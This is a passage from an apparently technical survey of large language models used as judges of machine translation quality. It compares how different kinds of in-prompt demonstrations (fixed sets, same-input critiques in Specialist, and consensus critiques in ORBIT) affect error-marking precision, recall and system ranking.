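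Using the best sets can make the list judge look better than it is. Suppose that 100 sets are equally good, each with a true correlation of 0.30, and that chance moves the measured values up or down with a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest of 100 such values lies on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean:

0.30 + 2.5 × 0.02 = 0.35

The winning set would appear to be 0.05 better than the others, but its score would probably fall to about 0.30 on new translations. The bias is smaller if some sets really are better, which the agreement between the results with and without references suggests. It disappears if the developer picks a set on one batch of translations and reports its result on another. Fernandes and colleagues appear to have picked the best sets and reported their results on the same WMT'22 test translations, while the zero-shot scores had no comparable advantage.

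Bison's gains in Chinese–English were only about 0.03, so they could disappear with a typical set. Unicorn's gains are more convincing, since three of the four were above 0.09. The published comparison of sets was for Bison, so Unicorn seems to have been tested with sets that did well with Bison. That would make its figures less vulnerable to this bias, though the test translations were the same.

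### Too many marked words

Fernandes and colleagues also checked whether the judge marked the same words as the raters. They measured precision over words instead of characters, and major recall, which is the share of words in the raters' major errors that the judge marked at any severity. These are the figures without references. The last row is for a much smaller model trained to mark wrong words.

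| Model | English–German, precision | English–German, major recall | Chinese–English, precision | Chinese–English, major recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bison | 0.119 | 0.520 | 0.224 | 0.311 |
| Unicorn | 0.150 | 0.580 | 0.229 | 0.488 |
| Trained word marker | 0.267 | 0.250 | 0.364 | 0.178 |

The PaLM-2 judges found many more of the major errors than the trained model did, but they also marked many more words that the raters had not. In English–German, the raters had marked only 15 of every 100 words that Unicorn marked. With references, Bison's recall for major errors rose to 0.749 and its precision fell to 0.095, about what a judge that marks almost everything would score. The judges found more than half of the words in major errors only in English–German, although Fernandes and colleagues state this result without limiting it to that language pair.

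The errors Unicorn marked were about five words long on average, and those the raters marked were about two. This difference in length explains only part of the low precision. If every five-word mark covered a two-word human mark, precision would be 0.40. Unicorn must therefore also have marked passages where the raters saw nothing wrong, although some of these may have contained errors the raters missed.

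The demonstrations could have encouraged this. A set has to contain at least three errors to pass the rejection rules, which makes it harder to include translations with few or none. If a judge learns how often errors occur from its prompt, as the summary judge did with scores, it will predict too many. Fernandes and colleagues did not test this, but a developer could by adding translations that raters found flawless to the demonstrations.

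### Three fixed demonstrations

Sampling requires a pool of expert critiques for each language pair, which is why Fernandes and colleagues tested AutoMQM on only two. Kocmi and Federmann (2023), in *GEMBA-MQM*, wanted a judge that would work for any pair, so they put the same three demonstrations in every prompt:

- An apology from customer service, translated from English into German. The major errors are the English word "involvement" in the German sentence and the omission of "the account holder". The minor ones are a grammar mistake and an overly familiar pronoun.
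- A news report on nuclear talks in Vienna, translated from English into Czech. The major errors are a repeated "in Vienna" and the omission of "stop-start", and the minor one is an unsuitable word for the two sides.
- A shop listing, translated from Chinese into English. Two errors are critical, a level above major: the addition of "of high-speed rail" and the mistranslation "go to the reviews". The minor error is an awkward "etc."

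The set has ten errors in four categories, so it would pass AutoMQM's rules on error counts and variety. It also has no flawless translation. Kocmi and Federmann noted that prompts suited to the language and subject usually do better, and they did not claim that fixed demonstrations were more accurate.

The judge still ranked translation systems very well. With GPT-4, it ordered 96.5% of system pairs as human raters did in the preliminary WMT'23 results, the highest figure of any method there. But this result cannot show whether fixed demonstrations are as good as sampled ones, because AutoMQM used different models and an earlier test. A system's rank is also based on an average over many translations, so a judge can get it right and still mark many of the wrong words.

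A comparison on the same model is hardly more conclusive about whether matching demonstrations to the language pair helps. Lu and colleagues used a separate demonstration for each language pair in their two-step prompt. With GPT-3.5 Turbo and no references, it ordered 89.4% of system pairs correctly on WMT'22, against 86.5% for GEMBA-MQM, which uses the same three demonstrations for every language pair. But an earlier version of GEMBA-MQM reached 89.8% with those same three demonstrations. It differed only in having one more error category in its instructions, "locale convention", which covers matters such as the format of dates and currencies.

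Kocmi and Federmann removed the locale category because the judge was misusing it. In a test on 15 languages, it accounted for 32% of all the errors that GPT-3.5 Turbo reported. One of these was "Euros" in a correct English translation of a Czech sentence about an entrance fee. None of the three demonstrations contains a locale error, so the prompt had no example of what belonged in the category. A fourth demonstration might have helped, but they changed the instructions instead. About half of these errors then moved to other categories, and the rest disappeared.

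Lu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *MQM-APE*, reused the three demonstrations with eight open models on WMT'22. The models' precision for marked words was 9.0% to 21.2%, about as low as PaLM-2's. The researchers then had each model correct every error it had reported and drop the errors whose correction did not improve the translation. This raised precision by at most 1.4 percentage points.

In 2025, *Same evaluation, more tokens* reused the three demonstrations and added an explanation to each error. In this version, the error for the omitted account holder has an empty span, because the missing words have no position in the German text. A measure that counts only marked characters in the translation would give the judge no credit for finding that error, even though the explanation describes it.

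## Specialist: critiques of other outputs for the same input

Developers often evaluate translation systems on the same few test sets for years, so when they test a new system, raters may already have marked the errors in older systems' translations of the same sentences. Finkelstein and colleagues at Google used these annotations as demonstrations for a judge called Specialist, which they described in 2024 and presented at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2025.

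For each new translation, the prompt contains critiques of other translations of the same input. If the judge has to review "The course begins first in March" as a translation of "Der Kurs beginnt erst im März", its demonstrations might be these:

- "The course starts first in March." Errors: "first", mistranslation, major.
- "The course only begins in May." Errors: "May", mistranslation, major.
- "The course doesn't start until March." No errors.

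Retrieving critiques by similarity is difficult because nobody yet knows what is wrong with the new output. Using critiques of other outputs for the same input partly avoids this problem, since different systems often make mistakes on the same word. A critique of another translation of this sentence therefore has a good chance of dealing with "erst", even though nobody searched for that word.

### Building and testing the prompt

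Specialist reviews a system's translations of a test set as follows:

1. Take one input and the new system's translation of it.
2. Collect the human critiques of all other systems' translations of that input.
3. Put them in the prompt, each with the input, the translation and a list of errors giving the wrong words, category and severity.
4. Add the new translation and have the model list its errors.
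5. Repeat with the next input, using a new set of demonstrations.

In the main version, one rater wrote all the critiques for a given input, though different inputs could have different raters. The method needs no training and no similarity measure.

To test it, Finkelstein and colleagues used translations from WMT'23 and WMT'24 that raters had already critiqued. They treated each system in turn as the new one and kept its critiques out of the prompt. WMT'23 had 12 systems for English–German, so each prompt held 11 demonstrations, which together contained an average of 34.8 marked errors. Chinese–English had 15 systems, so each prompt held 14 demonstrations, with an average total of 30.7 errors. The rater who wrote the demonstrations had also critiqued the held-out translation, and that critique served as the correct answer.

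Most of the tests used Gemini 1.5 Pro, with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as checks. Newer models have long overtaken all three, which date from 2024, so the differences between prompts are now more informative than the absolute scores.

### Comparison with the controls

The table gives character-level F1 from 0 to 100, averaged over two language pairs for WMT'23 and three for WMT'24. XCOMET, a model trained on errors marked by people, was the strongest automatic method for marking translation errors at the time.

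| Judge | WMT'23 | WMT'24 |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 51.59 | 35.59 |
| Shuffled demonstrations | 34.65 | 24.46 |
| Same rater, one different input | 27.06 | 19.96 |
| XCOMET | 33.50 | 16.23 |

The shuffled prompts used the same pool and number of critiques as Specialist but distributed them at random across the test set. They therefore still contained expert critiques from the right test set, in the right format and language pair. Specialist's 17-point lead on WMT'23 comes from giving each translation critiques of other translations of the same input by the same rater.

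The other control kept the same rater but took all the critiques from a single different input. It scored 24.5 points lower than Specialist on WMT'23, which suggests that it isn't enough for the judge to see one rater's habits or several versions of one sentence side by side.

It also did worse than shuffling, mainly because the judge missed more errors. In English–German, recall fell from 35.45 with shuffled prompts to 20.35, while precision fell only from 28.34 to 26.08. Finkelstein and colleagues suggest that the shuffled prompts did better because they sometimes included a critique of the test input. That can explain very little. With 460 English–German inputs and 11 demonstrations drawn at random, the expected number of such critiques per prompt is

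11 / 460 = 0.024

or about one in every 42 prompts, which is far too few to produce a gap of 8.6 points in F1. A more likely reason is that one sentence gives a misleading idea of how common errors are. If the chosen sentence is easy, the judge sees eleven nearly flawless translations and may expect the next one to be flawless too. But the two controls were about level in Japanese–Chinese on WMT'24, at 26.77 and 26.44, so the disadvantage of using a single input is not universal.

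Specialist also beat shuffling with the other two models. On WMT'23 English–German, it raised F1 from 33.58 to 48.32 with GPT-4o and from 35.02 to 48.49 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With Gemini, Specialist beat shuffling for every Chinese–English system and for every English–German system except the worst.

Both Specialist and the shuffled judge tended to score lower when judging the best translation systems. Finkelstein and colleagues attribute this to the judge's limited translation ability. Part of the drop may come from the measure, since good translations contain few marked characters and a single false alarm greatly lowers precision.

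### The number of critiques

Specialist beat XCOMET in both WMT'23 language pairs with three critiques per input. Its F1 kept rising up to 7 critiques for English–German and up to 12 for Chinese–English. In the earlier experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, which used the same demonstrations for every translation, the judge's correlation with raters levelled off at four demonstrations. Shuffled demonstrations also stopped helping sooner than same-input ones.

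The later gains came from precision. As the number of critiques grew, recall flattened in Chinese–English and began to fall in English–German, so the judge was becoming more selective. Finkelstein and colleagues compared prompts with 3 and 11 critiques in English–German, setting aside the errors reported with both. Of the remaining errors, 4,142 reported with 3 critiques exactly matched an error in the full set of 11 critiques, compared with 2,327 reported with 11. The additional critiques apparently helped the judge avoid marking the same words as errors where they were acceptable.

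Adding critiques of other inputs did not improve Specialist's F1. Combining the shuffled demonstrations with Specialist's own lowered F1 from 45.71 to 44.75 in English–German and from 57.47 to 57.36 in Chinese–English. Precision rose slightly and recall fell. A long prompt has room for many more critiques than Specialist uses, but critiques of unrelated sentences seem to be a poor use of that room.

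The developer therefore pays once for a few critiques per input. Popov and colleagues give a rate of about $4.90 per segment for professional linguists. At that rate, critiques of three translations of each of the 460 English–German inputs would cost roughly $6,750, and probably more if the inputs are longer than those segments. The developer could then judge any number of new systems on that test set, but would have to pay again for a new test set.

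### Copying and the Parrot baseline

A judge that sees a rater's marks on eleven translations of a sentence might do well just by copying them. To test how well copying alone works, Finkelstein and colleagues built an artificial judge called the Parrot, which takes every error marked in the demonstrations and marks the same words wherever they occur in the new translation.

With the demonstrations above, the Parrot would correctly mark "first" in "The course begins first in March" but would miss the same mistake in "The course initially begins in March."

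| WMT'23 | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, Parrot | 27.59 | 25.6 | 29.9 |
| English–German, Specialist | 45.71 | 45.0 | 46.4 |
| Chinese–English, Parrot | 36.52 | 34.9 | 38.3 |
| Chinese–English, Specialist | 57.47 | 54.1 | 61.4 |

The Parrot did slightly worse than the judge with shuffled demonstrations, so literal copying cannot explain Specialist's lead. Specialist's higher recall means it found errors whose exact words did not appear among the marked errors. Its higher precision means it often left words unmarked when they were wrong in another translation but right in the one being judged. In a published example, a Chinese writer complains that a text says "customer" in its title and "client" in its body. One system translated both words as "customer", which loses the point of the complaint. The new translation used "customer" only where it was correct,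 and Specialist did not mark it.

The Parrot is a weak baseline because it misses any error that differs from a demonstrated one by even a single letter. A harder test removed from the demonstrations every error whose words matched a real error in the new translation, along with any translation identical to the new one. This filter requires the correct answers, so it is useful only as an experiment, and it puts the judge at a disadvantage by removing genuine errors from its examples. F1 fell to 38.32 in English–German and 50.72 in Chinese–English, but the shuffled prompts reached only 31.49 and 37.80. With the filter, Specialist kept about half of its lead in English–German and two-thirds in Chinese–English.

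Even after filtering, 65% of the errors the judge reported in English–German, and 69% in Chinese–English, were identical to an error in the demonstrations, part of one, or contained one. Specialist therefore seems to work largely by transferring known errors to new wording. This is useful when systems keep making the same mistakes, but it's less reassuring for a new system that fails in ways no earlier one did.

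### Critiques from a different rater

In Specialist's main test, the demonstrations had the same input and rater as the new translation. WMT'23 also has second and third rounds of critiques, in which the same group of raters marked the translations again, but no rater marked the same translation twice. Finkelstein and colleagues put second-round critiques of the same input in the prompt and still compared the judge's marks with the first-round rater's.

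| Critiques in the prompt | English–German | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|
| Same input, same rater | 45.71 | 57.47 |
| Same input, different rater | 30.80 | 38.83 |
| One different input, same rater | 22.85 | 31.27 |
| Shuffled inputs and raters | 31.49 | 37.80 |

Changing the rater eliminated the gain in English–German and nearly all of it in Chinese–English. The English–German test set was divided among ten first-round raters, and the drop occurred for all of them. The judge's F1 ranged from 37 to 51 with each rater's own critiques and from 26 to 36 with the second-round rater's.

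The four rows do not fully separate the two kinds of match, because the third prompt restricts the judge to one input as well as one rater. An additional test using the right rater's critiques of many different inputs would show how much of a rater's style a judge can learn from unrelated sentences. This matters to a developer whose inputs are all new.

English–Spanish in WMT'24 offers a rough check, since different raters could critique different translations of the same input. The published English–Spanish F1 for shuffled prompts is probably a misprint, because it is identical to the English–German figure and does not fit the reported average. The average implies about 20.8, compared with 26.58 for Specialist. Finkelstein and colleagues attribute this lead of about 6 points, which is smaller than the 17 points in English–German and 11 in Japanese–Chinese, to the mixed raters. This is plausible,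 but the Spanish prompts also contained far fewer errors, 5.8 on average compared with 22.8 in English–German, so the judge had less to learn from.

### Detecting errors or imitating a rater

Specialist matched the first-round rater's marks better than other professional raters did. Its F1 was 45.71 in English–German and 57.47 in Chinese–English, compared with 34.91 and 38.68 for the second-round raters and 38.46 and 39.16 for the third-round raters. But Specialist was given up to 14 examples of how the first-round rater marked other translations of the same sentence, and the other raters were given none, so its higher F1 does not show that it detects errors better than a professional.

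All eight raters marked the same 270 translations in a small part of the Chinese–English test set, so Finkelstein and colleagues could show the judge each rater's critiques in turn and measure its agreement with all eight. The judge generally agreed best with the rater whose critiques it had been shown. It agreed with the other raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another.

A judge could pick up many things from one rater's critiques of a sentence. In the doctor's notice, one rater might mark "at Monday" and another only "Monday". One might treat a wrong preposition as minor and another as major, and a judge that finds the error but assigns a different severity from the rater gets only half the credit. A rater may also settle on one reading of an ambiguous source sentence and apply it to every translation. A judge that copies these choices will be right by that rater's standard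 and partly wrong by another's, even though its German hasn't changed.

Whether it is a problem for a judge to imitate a rater depends on the purpose. Finkelstein and colleagues argue that modelling one high-quality rater is often more useful than modelling several noisy ones. This is reasonable for ranking translation systems, since the comparison is fairer if every system is held to the same standard. The argument is much weaker when the goal is to find all the errors in a translation, because a judge that learns to mark what a rater marks can also learn to overlook what that rater overlooks.

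Combining raters might reduce this problem. In another test, Finkelstein and colleagues merged the second-round and third-round critiques of each input and used the result as demonstrations. F1 against the first-round rater barely moved, but the balance changed:

| Critiques in the prompt | English–German, precision | English–German, recall | Chinese–English, precision | Chinese–English, recall |
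|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second round | 30.87 | 30.74 | 36.65 | 41.30 |
| Second and third rounds merged | 26.65 | 36.56 | 29.91 | 53.93 |

They reply that the lower precision is probably not a real loss of quality. They argue that the first-round raters missed errors, so the judge was penalized for correctly finding them.

The figures allow a rough check of that reply. Recall divided by precision gives the amount of text the judge marked relative to the amount the first-round rater marked. For English–German, merging raised this ratio from 30.74/30.87 = 1.00 to 36.56/26.65 = 1.37. For every 100 characters the rater marked, the judge marked 37 more than before, but its credit for matches rose by only about 6. Roughly 15% of the extra text therefore earned credit. The same calculation gives 19% for Chinese–English.

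Some of the remaining text probably contains missed errors, since raters often overlook flaws and agree poorly with one another. But the reply holds only if most of the other 80% or so are real errors, and a judge that had just become less cautious would produce similar figures. Experts would have to inspect the extra marks to settle this. Merging also keeps every doubtful mark that either rater made. Raters could instead agree on one critique, and Popov and colleagues found that only such consensus critiques consistently improved a judge's marking of errors.

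Another way to depend less on one rater is to compare the judge with a group. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) treats each round of human marking as a separate annotator, replaces one round at a time with the model, and averages the agreement within the resulting groups. If that average is close to the agreement among the people alone, the model agrees with the others about as well as another person would. However, the study applies this to scores and error counts, so a judge could do well by reporting the right number of errors in the wrong places.

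### Beyond lists of translation errors

Specialist also worked when the demonstrations contained only scores. Finkelstein and colleagues measured how often the judge ranked two translations of the same input correctly, counting ties. On WMT'23, replacing shuffled demonstrations with matched ones raised this accuracy from 52.32% to 56.77% for English–German and from 49.32% to 55.93% for Chinese–English. Fernandes and colleagues had found that demonstrations almost never helped their scoring judge, which tended to repeat a score from the prompt. Repeating a score is a better guess when the demonstrations are translations of the same sentence, since a hard sentence may lower every system's score.

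The evidence outside translation is weaker. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations in which experts choose the better of two answers, same-input demonstrations did not significantly beat shuffled ones. The judge given shuffled demonstrations already agreed with the experts more than they agreed with one another, which left little measurable room for improvement. The MT-Bench data also did not have a single rater for each question, so the test could not repeat the conditions that had worked for translation.

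There appears to be no independent replication of Specialist with full error lists. The closest study is by Züfle, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *COMET-poly*, who tested a small trained metric and a prompted judge, Llama 3.3 70B, on WMT'24. They added either another translation of the same source or a translation of a similar source, with or without its human score. The figures are correlations with human scores, without reference translations:

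| Information added | Trained metric | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.105 | 0.266 |
| Translation of the same source | 0.160 | 0.245 |
| Translation of the same source, with its score | 0.267 | 0.276 |
| Translation of a similar source, with its score | 0.141 | 0.195 |

For the trained metric, a scored translation of the same source was much more useful than one of a similar source. This supports choosing examples from the same input rather than retrieving similar ones, at least for scores. The prompted judge gained 0.01 at most, and its result on a second, rank-based measure fell in the same test. Giving it several examples did not reliably help. These results give little support to Specialist's large gains, but the experiment omitted the lists of marked errors and the deliberate matching of raters, which may have produced those gains.

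The trained metric also improved when given another translation without a score. In the cases with the largest improvements, Züfle and colleagues found that the extra translation helped expose untranslated text, wrong numbers, unnecessary explanations and refusals to translate. They suggest that it served as a reference. The other translations in Specialist's prompts, up to 14 per sentence, could help in a similar way. This is unlikely to be the main cause of Specialist's gain, because the prompts with second-round critiques allowed the same kind of comparison and did no better than shuffled prompts.

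### Learning one person's standard from other inputs

Other studies use examples from the same rater but for different inputs, usually to predict that person's judgments. Merx, Vylomova and Kurniawan (2024), in *Generating bilingual example sentences with large language models as lexicography assistants*, studied sentences that a model had written to illustrate dictionary entries, together with their English translations. For each of three languages, two people rated 100 pairs from 1 to 5. Gemini 1.5 Pro was given ten randomly chosen pairs with one person's ratings and predicted that person's ratings for the other 90. This was done for each person.

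The ten demonstrations also included reasons for the ratings. The model had drafted these from the person's comments, if there were any, and from separate judgements of qualities such as how typical and how informative the sentence was. They were therefore a model's reconstruction of a critique and not quite a human one. The correlation between the predicted and actual ratings varied by person:

| Language | First annotator | Second annotator |
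|---|---|---|
| French | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Indonesian | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Tetun | 0.39 | 0.42 |

Merx and colleagues conclude that the demonstrations taught the model each person's preferences, but the correlations alone do not establish that. Gemini might have reached similar correlations with no demonstrations, or with the other annotator's, because some sentences are better than others by almost anyone's standard. This is most plausible for Tetun, a language of Timor-Leste, because the model made more obvious mistakes in it and the annotators agreed with each other fairly well.

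*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used 4,200 choices between pairs of chatbot answers, made by 32 trained annotators who could also declare a tie. To predict an annotator's next choice, the judge was given one, two, four or eight of that annotator's earlier choices, which raised its accuracy by up to 9.9 percentage points over a zero-shot judge. The largest gains came when the demonstrations included the annotator's explanations, recorded while they watched a replay of their work. Adding logs of what the annotator had looked at, and for how long, often lowered accuracy.

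The value of explanations is encouraging for critiques, which also give a reason with the verdict. The comparison with zero-shot prompting doesn't show how much the annotator's identity matters, because another person's explanations might also have clarified the task. Because He and colleagues drew only one random set of demonstrations for each annotator and condition, an unusually good or bad draw could have affected some results.

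More examples from the same person can help too. Sorensen and Choi (2025), in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter model to predict how individual raters would label irony, sarcasm and similar features of short texts. With as many of the rater's earlier labels as fitted in the prompt, typically 16 to 35, the model got 28.9% of the irony labels wrong, compared with 30.5% with only one. The difference was larger for ratings of whether two questions meant the same thing, where the average error fell from 0.216 to 0.119. The prompts for that dataset also included the four raters' explanations of their ratings. But the texts were mostly written by people, and the model had been trained specifically to learn from a rater's examples, so extra examples might help an ordinary judge less.

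### Matching the length of the text

A judge's demonstrations are usually single sentences or short passages, even when it has to review a whole document. *Same evaluation, more tokens* tested whether this mismatch makes judges miss errors. Its WMT'24 test texts were segments averaging 103 tokens (the short pieces of text a model processes), documents of 507 tokens, and groups of five documents with 2,713 tokens, counting both the source and its translation.

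Judges reported fewer errors per document as the texts grew longer, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku also became less accurate at ranking translation systems. *Same evaluation, more tokens* links this to the length of the judges' answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's error lists averaged about 300 tokens when it evaluated a whole document at once, but totaled about 1,000 when it evaluated the document's segments separately.

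To test whether short demonstrations were teaching the judge to write short lists of errors, the researchers replaced the usual three fixed demonstrations with five of roughly the same length as the text under review. The number of reported errors rose only marginally for long texts, and ranking accuracy still fell sharply. The test was imperfect because the longer demonstrations all came from English–German documents, while two of the three language pairs tested were Japanese–Chinese and English–Spanish. Even so, the result suggests that the judge's tendency to give short answers is hard to correct with a few long examples.

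Two other changes worked better. One was to give the judge the full document but ask it to review one sentence at a time, which kept the number of errors more stable and improved character-level F1 on long texts. The other was to fine-tune GPT-4o on 43,307 critiqued texts of all three lengths, after which it ranked systems about as well on long texts as on short ones. Demonstrations made less difference than either change, because using the three fixed demonstrations was not consistently better or worse than using none across models and text lengths.

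## ORBIT: annotation quality against number of examples

Specialist needs existing human critiques of other translations of the same sentences. For new texts, a developer often has to use the same demonstrations in every prompt, and can spend the annotation budget on more critiques or better ones. Popov and colleagues, at Yandex and HSE University, tested both options in *Beyond Prompts*, mainly on translations from English into Russian. They used the results to design ORBIT, a family of translation judges.

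### The marking scheme and the data

The raters followed RATE, a variant of MQM. Popov, Negodin and colleagues introduced it in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2025) because they thought MQM had too many categories and too few levels of severity. RATE has four categories for errors of meaning, such as mistranslation and omission, six for errors of form, such as grammar and fluency, and one for anything else. Severity runs from 1, for something other translators might not call an error, to 5, for a critical error. The rater also scores the whole translation from 0 to 100, once for accuracy and once for fluency.

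When RATE marks are converted to MQM, severities 4 and 5 become major errors, 2 and 3 become minor errors, and 1 is discarded. If a rater gave "Monday" in the doctor's notice a 5 and "at" a 2, the notice's MQM score would still be 6.

The test set has 600 translations, two for each of 300 English passages from WMT24 and WMT25. Three professional linguists independently critiqued every translation, taking a median of 14 minutes per passage. Two of the three critiques served as correct answers. Popov and colleagues scored each judge against both, using their lenient span-level F1, and averaged the results. They scored the third linguist the same way, and the resulting F1 of 45.5 was the human score that the judges had to match.

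To create the demonstrations, linguists critiqued a separate pool of eight English passages, each translated by 12 systems. They worked in overlapping groups, discussed their disagreements and settled on one critique per translation. At about $4.90 per translation, having one linguist critique all 96 would cost roughly $470. Even with four linguists per translation, the total would be under $2,000, not counting the discussions.

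### Three sources of critiques

The quality experiment used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and compared demonstrations from three sources, with three runs for each. Without demonstrations, the judge's F1 was 39.3.

- Critiques by the raters of the WMT25 evaluation lowered the mean to 37.0, and all three runs were below 39.3.
- RATE critiques by single experts, from the earlier study by Popov, Negodin and colleagues, gave a mean of 38.8, with runs between 37.5 and 40.3.
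- The consensus critiques were the only ones that consistently raised both F1 and the share of serious errors that the judge found.

The WMT25 raters used Error Span Annotation (ESA), a simpler scheme in which they mark major and minor errors without categories and then score the translation. Popov and colleagues had experts convert these marks to RATE's categories and severities so that all the demonstrations had the same form. But the conversion did not add errors that the raters had missed. On the 600 test translations, WMT raters found only 12.3% of the errors that the linguists marked, although 61.9% of the raters' marks matched a linguist's mark. Using such critiques as demonstrations therefore shows the judge many errors as acceptable text.

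The earlier RATE study suggests that the scheme itself explains little of this gap. It compared three groups of people on the same English–Russian translations from WMT24:

| Raters | Scheme | Median time per translation | Errors marked per translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT raters | ESA | 34 seconds | 0.65 |
| In-house evaluators | ESA | 2.46 minutes | 3.34 |
| Professional linguists | RATE | 6.31 minutes | 4.66 |

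The in-house evaluators marked five times as many errors as the WMT raters under the same scheme, though their guidelines included extra examples. The choice of raters and the time they take therefore seem to matter more than whether the form includes error categories.

The single experts whose critiques failed to help were also professionals who took their time, so care alone doesn't explain the result. Even careful raters miss errors that a colleague would catch. When pairs of in-house evaluators marked the same translations, the errors they marked overlapped by only 59%. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) found that a second pass over existing MQM marks improves them, whether the same rater or another person does it. Consensus critiques benefited from both a second look and a discussion.

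The three sources differed in their passages and translations as well as their critiques, so the eight passages in the consensus pool may have made better examples whatever their critiques. Popov and colleagues could test this by comparing the linguists' critiques of those passages from before and after the discussion as examples, which would keep the texts the same.

### Why ranking responded differently

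Popov and colleagues also measured how often the judge picked the better of two translations of the same passage. The source of the demonstrations made less difference here. The judge ranked 60.3% of pairs correctly for accuracy without demonstrations, and between 63.4% and 64.5% with each of the three sources, including the WMT critiques that had lowered F1.

A judge can rank two translations correctly without finding most of their errors. Suppose the linguists mark three major errors in one translation and one in the other, for MQM scores of 15 and 5. A judge that finds one error in the first and none in the second gives them 5 and 0, which is the right order even though it missed three of the four errors. If sparse demonstrations make a judge overlook errors about equally in both translations, they will lower its F1 much more than they affect its ranking. The rankings for accuracy and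 fluency don't use the error list, since they compare the judge's separate scores from 0 to 100.

The improvement in ranking is also less certain than it looks, because there are only 300 pairs. A rise of four points means 12 more correct pairs, and a figure near 60% has a standard error of about 2.8 points. With the single experts' critiques, fluency ranking fell slightly, from 65.3% to 63.9%.

### One, two, four or eight demonstrations

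Popov and colleagues next drew random sets of one, two, four and eight demonstrations from the consensus pool, with five draws for each size. Average results barely changed with set size. Larger sets helped the model find slightly more of the serious errors, but their main advantage was more consistent results from draw to draw. Single demonstrations were noticeably less reliable than sets of two or more, which performed much alike.

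This can happen, for example, in a hypothetical pool where half the translations have two marked errors and half have eight, if the judge expects new translations to have about as many errors as its demonstrations. With one demonstration, the judge expects either two or eight errors, and both are wrong for a typical batch. With four, the average is between 3.5 and 6.5 in 14 draws out of 16. The average over all possible draws is five in both cases, so adding demonstrations reduces the risk of a bad prompt without improving the average prompt. The lower risk still matters to a developer who uses one fixed prompt, because they get only one draw.

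Five draws give only a rough measure of variation, and the small pool probably made the large sets look more consistent than they would have with a larger pool. A random set of eight from the 96 translations covers, on average, more than five of the eight passages, so any two such sets share much of their source text.

The result also differs from two earlier ones. Fernandes and colleagues' judge improved with up to four demonstrations, but their older models could hardly produce a usable error list without examples. Specialist kept improving with up to 7 or 12 demonstrations because each added critique was about the sentence under review. In the ORBIT experiment, the instructions already described the format and the demonstrations were about other texts, so a fifth or sixth example had less to add.

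ORBIT never varied annotation quality and the number of examples together. Every set in its number experiment came from the consensus pool, so the experiment doesn't show whether more single-expert critiques could make up for their gaps. More WMT critiques might even do harm, if the judge treats each one as further evidence that errors are rare.

### Covering the kinds of error

Randomly drawn examples tend to repeat the common errors. In the test set, two linguists' critiques of a translation together contained an average of 6.06 fluency errors but only 0.01 omissions. Popov and colleagues therefore also built sets of examples that covered as many error categories and severities as possible, much as AutoMQM rejected sets with too little variety. Two examples covered about 85% of the categories and severities, three covered 96% and four covered all of them.

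| Demonstrations | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.8 | 30.9 | 39.3 |
| Two | 51.1 | 39.8 | 44.8 |
| Three | 53.4 | 35.8 | 42.9 |
| Four | 53.2 | 37.8 | 44.2 |

Going from 85% to full coverage brought no gain. The dip at three is probably noise, since there is no obvious reason for three demonstrations to be worse than both two and four. The gain over the empty prompt is much larger, but it combines the effects of coverage and the consensus critiques.

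Most of that gain came from recall. Dividing recall by precision shows that the judge marked 57 errors for every 100 the linguists marked when it had no demonstrations, and 78 when it had two. About 9 of the 21 extra marks (roughly 44%) matched an error in the linguists' critiques. The third linguist's precision was 44.3%, so the judge's extra marks were about as precise as that linguist's. AutoMQM's judges also saw demonstrations full of errors, but they marked far more errors than the raters did.

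### Examples inside the instructions

The 39.3 for the judge without demonstrations needs careful interpretation because the judge's instructions already contained examples. Alongside each category's definition, Popov and colleagues included short samples of wrong text to show where one category ends and another begins. These samples are not demonstrations, since none is a full translation with its critique, but they give the judge some of the same information.

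The researchers compared these instructions with two other versions, one with the definitions but no samples and one with only a brief task description, the severity scale and the output format. The figures are F1 for GPT-5.2:

| Instructions | No demonstrations | Two demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | 34.2 | 45.7 |
| Full definitions | 31.2 | 44.9 |
| Full definitions with samples | 39.3 | 44.8 |

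Adding the samples to the definitions raised F1 by 8.1 points when the prompt had no demonstrations, but made no difference when it had two. With two demonstrations, the brief instructions did slightly better than either longer version. Popov and colleagues conclude that good demonstrations can partly replace a detailed description of the categories.

This also affects how to interpret the quality experiment. The judge did worse with the WMT critiques than with a prompt that already contained sample errors. The critiques might still have helped a judge with the brief instructions, whose F1 started five points lower.

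The order of the experiments matters for the same reason. Popov and colleagues fixed one choice before testing the next because trying every combination would have been impractical. If they had made a final choice of instructions before adding demonstrations, they would have kept the longest version. They later revisited the instructions, but didn't repeat the quality or number experiments with the brief version.

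The value of the samples seems to depend on the model. Adding them to the full definitions raised F1 by 1.5 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and lowered it by 0.2 with Gemini 3 Flash. Adding two demonstrations to the samples raised F1 by a further 9.7 and 10.4 points, respectively, so the evidence that demonstrations help is much stronger.

Better demonstrations did not make up for weaker instructions, however. GEMBA-MQM's F1 rose from 27.0 with its own three fixed demonstrations to 34.7 with the two consensus ones, but this was still 11 points below the brief RATE instructions with the same two demonstrations.

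### Comparison with the linguists

The brief instructions and the two demonstrations make up ORBIT-SC, the version that calls a model once per translation. With GPT-5.4, its F1 was 48.7, compared with 45.5 for the third linguist. A version that merges the reports of three different models reached 52.1. The same two demonstrations worked much worse with some other models. DeepSeek-V3.2 reached only 24.6 and marked about 12 non-trivial errors per translation, compared with about five for a linguist.

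ORBIT-SC's lead over the linguist depends on the lenient way of counting matches. Popov and colleagues also report a stricter measure, which gives credit in proportion to how much of each span overlaps. Their reported changes imply that the linguist's F1 falls from 45.5 to about 40, while that of ORBIT-SC with GPT-5.4 falls from 48.7 to about 35. The judge often finds the right place but marks too much text around it. In a third comparison, GPT-5.4 decided which marks described the same error. The linguist then scored 53.1, and ORBIT-SC scored between 51.7 and 54.1, depending on which model was the judge. GPT-5.4 was also one of the judges under test, so this comparison may have the same biases as the judges.

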